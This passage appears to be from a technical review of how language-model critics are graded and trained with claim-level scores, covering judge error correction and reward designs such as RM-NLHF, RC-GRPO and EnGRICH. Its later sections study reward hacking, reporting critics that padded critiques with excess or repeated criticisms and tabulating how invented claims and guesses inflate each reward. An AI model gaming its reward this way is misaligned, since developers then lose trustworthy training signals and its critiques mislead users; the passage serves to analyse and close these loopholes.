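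The most serious problem is that $s$ and $t$ can differ from one critic to another. GPT-5.4 tended to reject good criticisms by people and accept bad ones by models. Suppose a human critic and a model both have a true precision of 0.80, and the judge has $s = 0.85$ and $t = 0.90$ for the human but $s = 0.95$ and $t = 0.60$ for the model. The human's measured precision is 0.70 and the model's is 0.84. Correcting both scores with the same $s$ and $t$ still leaves the model ahead, even though their true precision is equal.

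### When one model does every step

MetaCritique uses GPT-4 for every step except the arithmetic. A single model often repeats the same factual mistake at every step, so later steps can miss earlier errors, many of which they would catch if the errors at each step were independent.

Suppose the grading model wrongly gives 1913, the year Canberra was named, as the year it became the capital. Its reference answer gives 1913, and its reference critique corrects the date to 1913. The model then marks a critic's correct claim of 1927 as false, and gives a claim of 1913 credit for both precision and recall. MetaCritique's prompt warns the judge that the reference answer may be flawed, but the warning won't help if the judge makes the same error. If 5% of reference answers contain such an error and an independent judge would miss one in ten of them, the error goes uncaught in 0.5% of cases. If the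 judge always makes the same error, the figure is 5%.

The critics most likely to share the grading model's factual errors are the model itself and other models trained on similar text or on its output. These errors therefore favour critiques that resemble the grader's own. The gold scores in MetaCritique can't fully reveal this bias because the annotators replaced GPT-4 only as a judge.

Researchers often check a grading model by comparing it with a second one. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had judged. The two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims, with Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.84. Agreement was no higher when Gemini had written the text. This is good evidence that Gemini did not favour its own work, but weaker evidence that its verdicts were right.

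When two judges give different verdicts on a true-or-false question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 10% of claims, their average error rate must be at least 5%. It could be much higher, because the comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both judges make, such as accepting the same false claim. Bouchard's two models also worked from the same extracted claims and the same Wikipedia articles, so comparing their verdicts could not reveal errors in the claims or the articles.

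DecMetrics has a related weakness. Its checking model was 99.1% accurate on Huang's test data, but 72.0% and 83.3% accurate on two standard datasets of sentence pairs. The test data came from the same process as the training data, in which one language model split Wikipedia summaries and a model then checked the splits. Some of the drop is expected because the standard datasets pose a more general task. But the 99.1% mostly shows that the checker learned which splits that process labels as good.

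### What helps

Requiring a quotation from the critique beside each extracted claim, as Gusev and Li and colleagues do, makes many errors easy to catch. A simple program can search the critique for each quotation and discard any claim whose quotation isn't there, which removes many invented claims. It can also list sentences that no quotation comes from, to help a person find omissions, and flag claims that share a quotation, which may be duplicates or pieces of a claim that was split too finely. But even when the quotation is accurate, the claim can reverse the critique's point or correct its mistake, so someone still has to read the two together.

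Wanner and colleagues recommend a filter that removes any claim the original sentence doesn't support. For critiques, the filter should check whether the critic made the claim, not whether the claim is true. This removes claims that were invented or reversed. It won't restore missing claims or remove duplicates, and a claim that doesn't identify its subject, such as "It is not on the coast", will pass if the critic wrote exactly that.

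The filter can also change scores in ways that have little to do with extraction. It raised FActScore in 80 of 84 combinations of language model and splitting method. With the finest prompt, ChatGPT's score rose from 48.2% to 55.8%, although the filter removed only about 1 claim in 37. If all the claims were pooled, removing that many could add no more than about 1.4 points. The rest of the increase must come from averaging over biographies, probably because some very short responses, such as refusals to answer, lost every claim and dropped out of the average. A study that filters claims should report how many critiques are left with no claims.

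Checking a sample by hand is the only one of these methods that can find every kind of error, as long as the checker reads the original critique and not just the list of claims. The sample should consist of whole critiques, since errors cluster. The checker should record whether each error affected a true or a false claim, not just count the errors, because omitting a false claim has the opposite effect on precision from omitting a true one.

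Using several judges helps to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If three judges each have $s = t = 0.88$ and err independently, a majority vote raises both rates to 0.96, and the measured gap between critics is 0.92 of the true gap instead of 0.76. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote changes nothing. Models from different developers are a better choice than three runs of one model, but Kim and colleagues found that judges from three developers agreed with one another on significance far more than with the scientists. It is more dependable to have a person check the claims the judges disagree on, along with a random sample of the claims they agree on, since only that sample can reveal shared mistakes.

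An evaluator can estimate $t$ with little work by planting false claims in critiques and counting how many the judge rejects. This also tests shared beliefs, because the person who planted the claims knows the right verdicts. Planted claims may be easier to spot than a critic's real mistakes, so the estimate is likely to be too high.

The safest correction is to have people label a random subset of each critic's claims, then subtract the judge's average error on that subset from its score for all of that critic's claims. This doesn't require $s$ or $t$. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a critic's 1,000 claims. On a random 200 of them, it accepts 81% and people accept 70%, so the estimate is 0.80 − (0.81 − 0.70) = 0.69. The correction works even if the judge is harsher on some critics than others, because each critic has a separate subset. It also works for F1 if people label whole critiques.

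Adding the judge's verdicts to the human labels may narrow the confidence interval only slightly. If the judge in this example wrongly accepts 14% of the claims and wrongly rejects 3%, the 95% interval is about ±5.7 points, compared with ±6.4 from the 200 human labels alone (treating the claims as independent). The 800 extra automatic verdicts then narrow the interval about as much as 50 more human labels would.

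## Claim-level scores as training rewards

A grading error in an evaluation gives a critic the wrong score, but in a training reward it also teaches the critic to repeat whatever caused the error. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many outputs, each output is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model tends to find any trick that raises the score without improving the output. Researchers call this reward hacking.

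Most attempts to train critics on claim-level scores involve generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one.

### Why rewarding the pick reinforces bad critiques

The usual reward is 1 if the model picks the answer that people preferred and 0 if it doesn't. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model judge the same pair of answers several times, often eight, and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. Training then makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely.

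If five of the eight picks are right, the average is 0.625, so each right pick gets +0.375. One of the five critiques may have found a factual error, another may have praised the winner's headings, and a third may have been a guess with a justification attached. All three get the same credit, which applies to every word of the critique as well as the pick.

This is much less of a problem in mathematics, because it is hard to reach the right number by invalid steps. Wang and colleagues checked models' solutions to 500 mathematical problems and found that right answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning. When models pick between two answers, flawed critiques are common even when the pick is right. The rate was usually 20% to 30% but reached 44% for a small open model trained on picks alone. A wrong pick almost always came with a flawed critique.

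### The test on 49 critiques

Wang and colleagues needed an automatic way to recognise good critiques so they could reward them. They labelled 49 model-written critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and measured how often each scoring method agreed with the labels. One method had a model judge each critique as a whole. The others compared each critique with a human critique of the same pair, counting either all arguments or only the core ones (the decisive reasons described earlier).

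| Scoring method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the critique whole | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| F1 over all arguments | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Recall over all arguments | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Precision over all arguments | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| F1 over core arguments | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

With 49 cases, each case changes a score by two percentage points. Gemini's 0.94 for recall and 0.92 for core F1 correspond to 46 and 45 cases, so they differ by one case. The 95% interval for 45 out of 49 is about 0.81 to 0.97. The gap between core F1 and whole judging is nine cases, which is less likely to be due to chance.

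That gap still doesn't show that counting claims works better than judging the critique as a whole. The whole-critique judge was given the question and both answers, but only the other methods received the human critique. Some of their advantage must come from that extra information, and the experiments did not include a whole-critique judge that had it.

The comparison between all and core arguments is also weak because the two prompts are nearly identical. Even the "all arguments" prompt defines an argument as a decisive reason that could justify the choice by itself.

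The accuracy figures have no baseline either, because the paper does not report how many of the 49 critiques were correct. GPT-4o mini's accuracy of 0.27 is far worse than guessing, which would happen if most of the critiques were flawed and the model approved nearly all of them. A judge that rejected every critique would then score about 0.73, as high as Gemini did when judging critiques whole.

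### RM-NLHF: a bonus for sound critiques

Wang and colleagues chose core F1 with GPT-5 mini, which costs much less than Gemini. Their method, RM-NLHF, named after the title of their paper, uses this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has an invalid format} \\ 0 & \text{if the pick is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the pick is right} \end{cases}$$

$R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the core F1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus.

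The threshold makes the bonus depend on the critique's length. When a fatal error is the only reference point, a critic that finds it and adds one other decisive reason has an F1 of 2/3 and gets the bonus. With two other reasons, F1 is exactly 1/2 and the critic gets no bonus, just as if it had missed the error.

A bonus also doesn't stop GRPO from reinforcing bad critiques. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and, of eight picks, two are right with sound critiques, three are right with unsound ones, and three are wrong. The rewards are 1.5, 1 and 0, and their average is 0.75. The unsound critiques with right picks still get +0.25. Training discourages them only when the group's average is above 1, which requires nearly every pick to be right. (RM-NLHF also divides by the group's standard deviation, but this leaves the signs unchanged.)

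Human critiques were available for only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the two answers and the critique. MetaRM doesn't extract or match any claims, so for nearly four out of five pairs the reward is only a prediction of the claim-level score. They kept updating MetaRM during training because a frozen copy became less accurate as the critic's writing changed. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed did worse than rewarding picks alone.

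#### What RM-NLHF gained

The paper reports that its 7-billion-parameter model picked correctly 64.8% of the time on average over seven benchmarks, and 61.6% when trained without the bonus. But the first model's seven benchmark scores average only 63.4%, while the other averages in the same table are correct. The gain from the bonus is therefore probably 1.9 points, not 3.2.

Two other experiments are more informative about the critiques and their use. In one, Wang and colleagues trained chatbots with each reward model, and four other language models compared the results. On average, they preferred the RM-NLHF chatbot 52.3% of the time and the pick-only chatbot 39.4%, and the rest were ties. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers by making only the changes requested in a critique. With RM-NLHF's critiques, 143 of 164 programming answers passed their tests, compared with 135 with the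 pick-only model's critiques. On 500 mathematical problems, the difference was about seven answers.

The critiques also became blunter, using words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. This could mean that the critic reports more real faults, or only that it learned to sound severe.

### RC-GRPO: multiplying the pick by its reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a separate team from RM-NLHF's, trained reward models with RC-GRPO, which gives no credit for a right pick without good reasons. They call a right pick made for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", although the term usually refers to a model that hides its aims.

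In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both pick the answer that people preferred. o3-mini credits that answer for its emoji, its clear labels and the mention of the character limit in its heading, which match none of the four human reasons. o3 checks the actual lengths and finds that the rejected answer never names the product, and it matches three of the four.

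GPT-5 built the reference lists by splitting human explanations into separate reasons and dropping generic opinions and duplicates. The researchers inspected 93 random cases and judged the lists faithful to the original explanations. They kept only lists with three to seven reasons, then scored 19 models on the share of human reasons each recovered, with partial credit for partial matches. Each model could give at most five reasons, and even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human ones.

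Replacing the matching model, Qwen3 Plus, with DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed the models' scores ($R^2$ = 0.983). This suggests that the scores don't depend much on which of the two does the matching, but both used the same GPT-5 lists, and their average scores could agree closely even if they disagreed on many individual critiques.

#### Average Precision as a reward

For training, RC-GRPO multiplies the result of the pick (1 or 0) by Average Precision, a measure that rewards a critic for putting matching reasons near the top of its list. If the human critique has $h$ reasons, then

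$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k} P@k \times \mathbb{I}(k)$$

where $P@k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match, and $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if reason $k$ matches and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the human critique has four reasons and the critic matches two. If those come first, AP is (1 + 1)/4, or 0.50. If they come fourth and fifth, after three misses, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16.

In the earlier group of eight, the three right picks would now get no reward if their critiques matched no reason in the human critique, so GRPO would discourage them. But a valid reason missing from the human critique also gets no reward, so RC-GRPO will sometimes penalize a critic for a valid critique.

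Wang, Liu and colleagues report accuracies of 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, two tests of reward models. These are about 3 and 7 points higher than with training on picks alone. The share of human reasons recovered rose from 25% to 37% with their reward, but fell with training on picks alone.

### EnGRICH: a list of points the critique should make

Li and colleagues don't match the critic's claims against a human critique during training. In EnGRICH, one model reads the question and both answers and writes a rubric of one to five keypoints. A second model, the verifier, labels each keypoint MATCH if the critique covers it fully and correctly, MISSING if the critique omits it or covers only part of it, and INCORRECT if the critique contradicts it. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the numbers of keypoints with each label,

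$$P = \frac{m}{m+e} \qquad R = \frac{m}{m+u+e} \qquad \text{Keypoint-F1} = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A wrong pick gets 0, and a right one gets 1 plus half its Keypoint-F1.

This precision ignores any claim outside the rubric. Suppose answer A describes Canberra correctly, while answer B gives the wrong year and puts the city on the coast. The rubric has three keypoints: B's year is wrong, B's location is wrong, and A explains that Parliament moved in 1927. A critic picks A and reports both of B's errors, but also falsely claims that B invents a population figure, misspells Melbourne and copies from an encyclopedia.

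The labels are two MATCH and one MISSING, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3 and Keypoint-F1 is 4/5, or 0.80. The reward is 1.4. Deleting the three invented claims changes none of these numbers. An F1 that counted all five of the critic's claims would be 4/8, or 0.50, and deleting the invented claims would raise it to 0.80.

Within the rubric, the formula encourages guessing. Suppose a critic's current score is $q$ and it is unsure about a keypoint. Mentioning the keypoint raises the expected score if the chance of a MATCH, as opposed to INCORRECT, is above $q/2$. That threshold is never above one half, so a guess with an even chance of being right raises the expected score whenever a keypoint is still missing. The verifier makes guessing harder by requiring every essential detail and counting a vague remark as MISSING.

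The verifier already receives both answers, so it could also check the critic's other claims. If $x$ of them are false, adding $x$ to the denominator of $P$ gives an F1 of $2m/(2m+u+2e+x)$. The Canberra critique would then score 0.50.

#### Learning from groups where every pick is wrong

If all eight picks are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from GRPO. EnGRICH then selects one of the critiques at random, shows the model the rubric and the labels, and asks for a revision without revealing the right pick. If the revision makes the right pick, it replaces the original in the group, and its reward differs from the other seven.

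Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had human critiques. A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, built rubrics from these critiques to train the rubric writer. On the other 48,000 pairs, the rubric writer was rewarded when its rubrics scored critiques with right picks above those with wrong ones. This could bring back the original problem, because a keypoint can separate right picks from wrong ones without describing a real fault. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither this objective nor a fixed verifier rules out reward hacking.

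#### Results and their replication of earlier methods

The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks for two starting models, with each method trained by the same team.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Reward for the pick only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

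EnGRICH leads by about three points on both models. The earlier methods do about as well as rewarding the pick alone, though RM-NLHF does slightly worse on Gemma. RC-GRPO was at a disadvantage because it needs human critiques and could use only the 12,000 pairs that had them. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than their baselines, so these results are weaker evidence against RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO than an independent replication would be.

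### Common Correct F1 and the ablation on critique quality

A critic that picks better will usually write better critiques too, which makes it hard to compare critique quality between models. Common Correct F1, which Li and colleagues adopt from the RC-GRPO paper, uses only the pairs on which every compared model picked correctly. In their version, GPT-5.5 lists the human critique's points, extracts the claims from the critique under test, and rates every possible match from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. An ordinary program then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, $M$. With $a$ claims and $h$ human points, the score is

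$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a+h}$$

Suppose a critique makes six claims, three of which match points in a four-point reference, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Its overall score is twice the sum of those matches divided by the total number of claims and reference points, or 3.5/10 = 0.35. Unlike Keypoint-F1, this score counts claims outside the reference, so invented claims lower it. But the set of pairs depends on which models are included. Adding one weak model removes the pairs it gets wrong, which are probably harder than average, and changes every other model's score.

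Li and colleagues removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time and evaluated the resulting critiques. One measure was outcome-process inconsistency, the share of a model's correct picks whose critiques have a core F1 of 0.5 or less, so lower is better.

| Version | Common Correct F1, Qwen | Inconsistency, Qwen | Common Correct F1, Gemma | Inconsistency, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 18.18 | 28.09 | 19.36 | 17.14 |
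| No Keypoint-F1 in the reward | 14.46 | 34.17 | 14.96 | 25.81 |
| No guided revision | 17.31 | 30.48 | 18.22 | 19.92 |
| Rubric writer frozen after its initial training | 15.65 | 33.85 | 16.37 | 23.02 |
| Rubrics used only on pairs with human critiques | 16.35 | 32.72 | 17.44 | 22.14 |

Removing Keypoint-F1 from the reward hurts critique quality most and lowers average benchmark accuracy by about two points on each model. Common Correct F1 rose, whereas it would probably have fallen if the critic had learned to exploit the invention loophole by filling its critiques with claims outside the rubric. The researchers also report that critiques from the different methods had comparable lengths. Together, these results are moderate evidence that the critic did not exploit the loophole in this training run, which made a single pass over the data.

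Even the best version scores below 20 out of 100, though, and 28% of the Qwen model's correct picks still have critiques that are flawed by the second measure.

The claim-extraction prompt behind these scores has the sensible rules described earlier, and it hides the human critique and the model's identity from GPT-5.5. But Li and colleagues report no human check of the extracted claims. GPT-5.5 also built the reference lists and judged the matches. Li and colleagues used it as the judge again when they tested the rubric writer and the verifier separately on 200 questions. The risk of having one model do every step therefore applies here too.

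### MultiCritique: filtering flaws before training

Claim-level judgments can also be used to select training data, rather than directly as the reward. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* does this with a method called MultiCritique. GPT-4 and three other models critique the same answer separately, because early trials showed that models are easily influenced by one another's critiques. Each model receives a description of the task, criteria written for it and, except in mathematics and coding, a reference answer. GPT-4 then sorts every flaw unit into quality categories, drops or corrects the bad units and merges the good ones into a single critique. The process produced 32,100 examples for a smaller model to imitate.

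The same verdicts also supply preference pairs. A critique's total severity is the sum of its units' severity scores, which run from 1 to 5. If the totals for two critiques of the same answer differ by more than 5, the critique with the lower total is the preferred one. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning.

A critique with no units has a total severity of 0, the best possible score. The total measures the error in a critique but not the faults it misses, so it favours short critiques. MultiCritique partly corrects this with a second filter. Four small models each revise the answer eight times with each critique, and a pair stays in the data only if the preferred critique leads to better revisions on average. A reward model scores the revisions, except in mathematics, where the final answer is checked exactly. MetaCritique's revision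 experiment uses the same idea, but MultiCritique applies it to every pair before training. An empty critique would seldom pass this filter, since it gives the reviser nothing to work with.

The reinforcement learning stage raised the model's score by 6.3 points on CriticEval, a benchmark that grades critiques, but by only 0.51 points on CriticBench. Nearly all of the model's advantage of more than 20 percent over models trained on other critique datasets came from imitating the filtered critiques.

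### How a critic could exploit each reward

RM-NLHF reports two kinds of reward hacking in its training runs. The first reward was recall, and the critic learned to write an excessive number of criticisms. Its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. Recall had the highest accuracy with Gemini on the 49 labelled critiques, but the critic that wrote them had never been trained to raise recall. A test on existing critiques can't show how a measure will hold up once a model is trained to raise it.

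Changing to F1 solved that problem, but long training runs produced another. The critic repeated the same criticisms, its outputs became very long, and its critique reward rose while its picks got worse. The grading model is prompted to count only unique arguments, so repetition shouldn't have raised the reward, but either that model or MetaRM must have rewarded it anyway. The researchers therefore added a rule that any repetitive critique scores 0.

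Suppose the reference or rubric has four points and a critic has found two of them. The table shows how much four rewards change when the critic pads its critique.

| What the critic writes | Recall | F1 over the critic's claims | Average Precision | Keypoint-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching claims | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Those two, then eight invented faults | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
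| Those two, then eight guesses, of which only the last matches | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| The two claims, three times each | 0.50 | 0, with the repetition check | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Only F1 over the critic's claims falls whenever the critic invents faults. Average Precision falls when a miss comes before a match, but not when misses come at the end of the list. RC-GRPO limits critics to five reasons in evaluation but not in training, so in training the critic can keep adding guesses after its best points. RC-GRPO's one-to-one matching does prevent a single broad reason from matching several human ones.

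All four rewards also share a weakness that padding doesn't reveal. The human critiques all come from HelpSteer3, so a critic may learn which complaints its annotators usually make, such as that an answer ignores part of the request. It could then often be right without reading closely. Matching its critiques against human critiques of other pairs, as Liang and colleagues did with reviews of other papers, would show how much of the score comes from these common complaints.

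The safeguards have been tested unevenly. RM-NLHF tested the rule that a wrong pick earns no critique reward. Without it, average accuracy fell from 63.4% (the corrected figure) to 62.8%, and the critiques' similarity to human ones stalled or declined late in training. For the switch from recall to F1 and the repetition check, the paper describes what went wrong before but gives no measurements. EnGRICH and RC-GRPO also withhold the critique reward when the pick is wrong, but EnGRICH's ablations don't remove that rule.

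None of these reinforcement learning rewards directly checks whether a criticism that isn't in the reference is true. A reward could be tested with the method suggested earlier for judges, by planting false claims in critiques and checking that the reward falls. Repeating the test on critiques from late in training would show whether the critic had found a kind of false claim that the reward misses.
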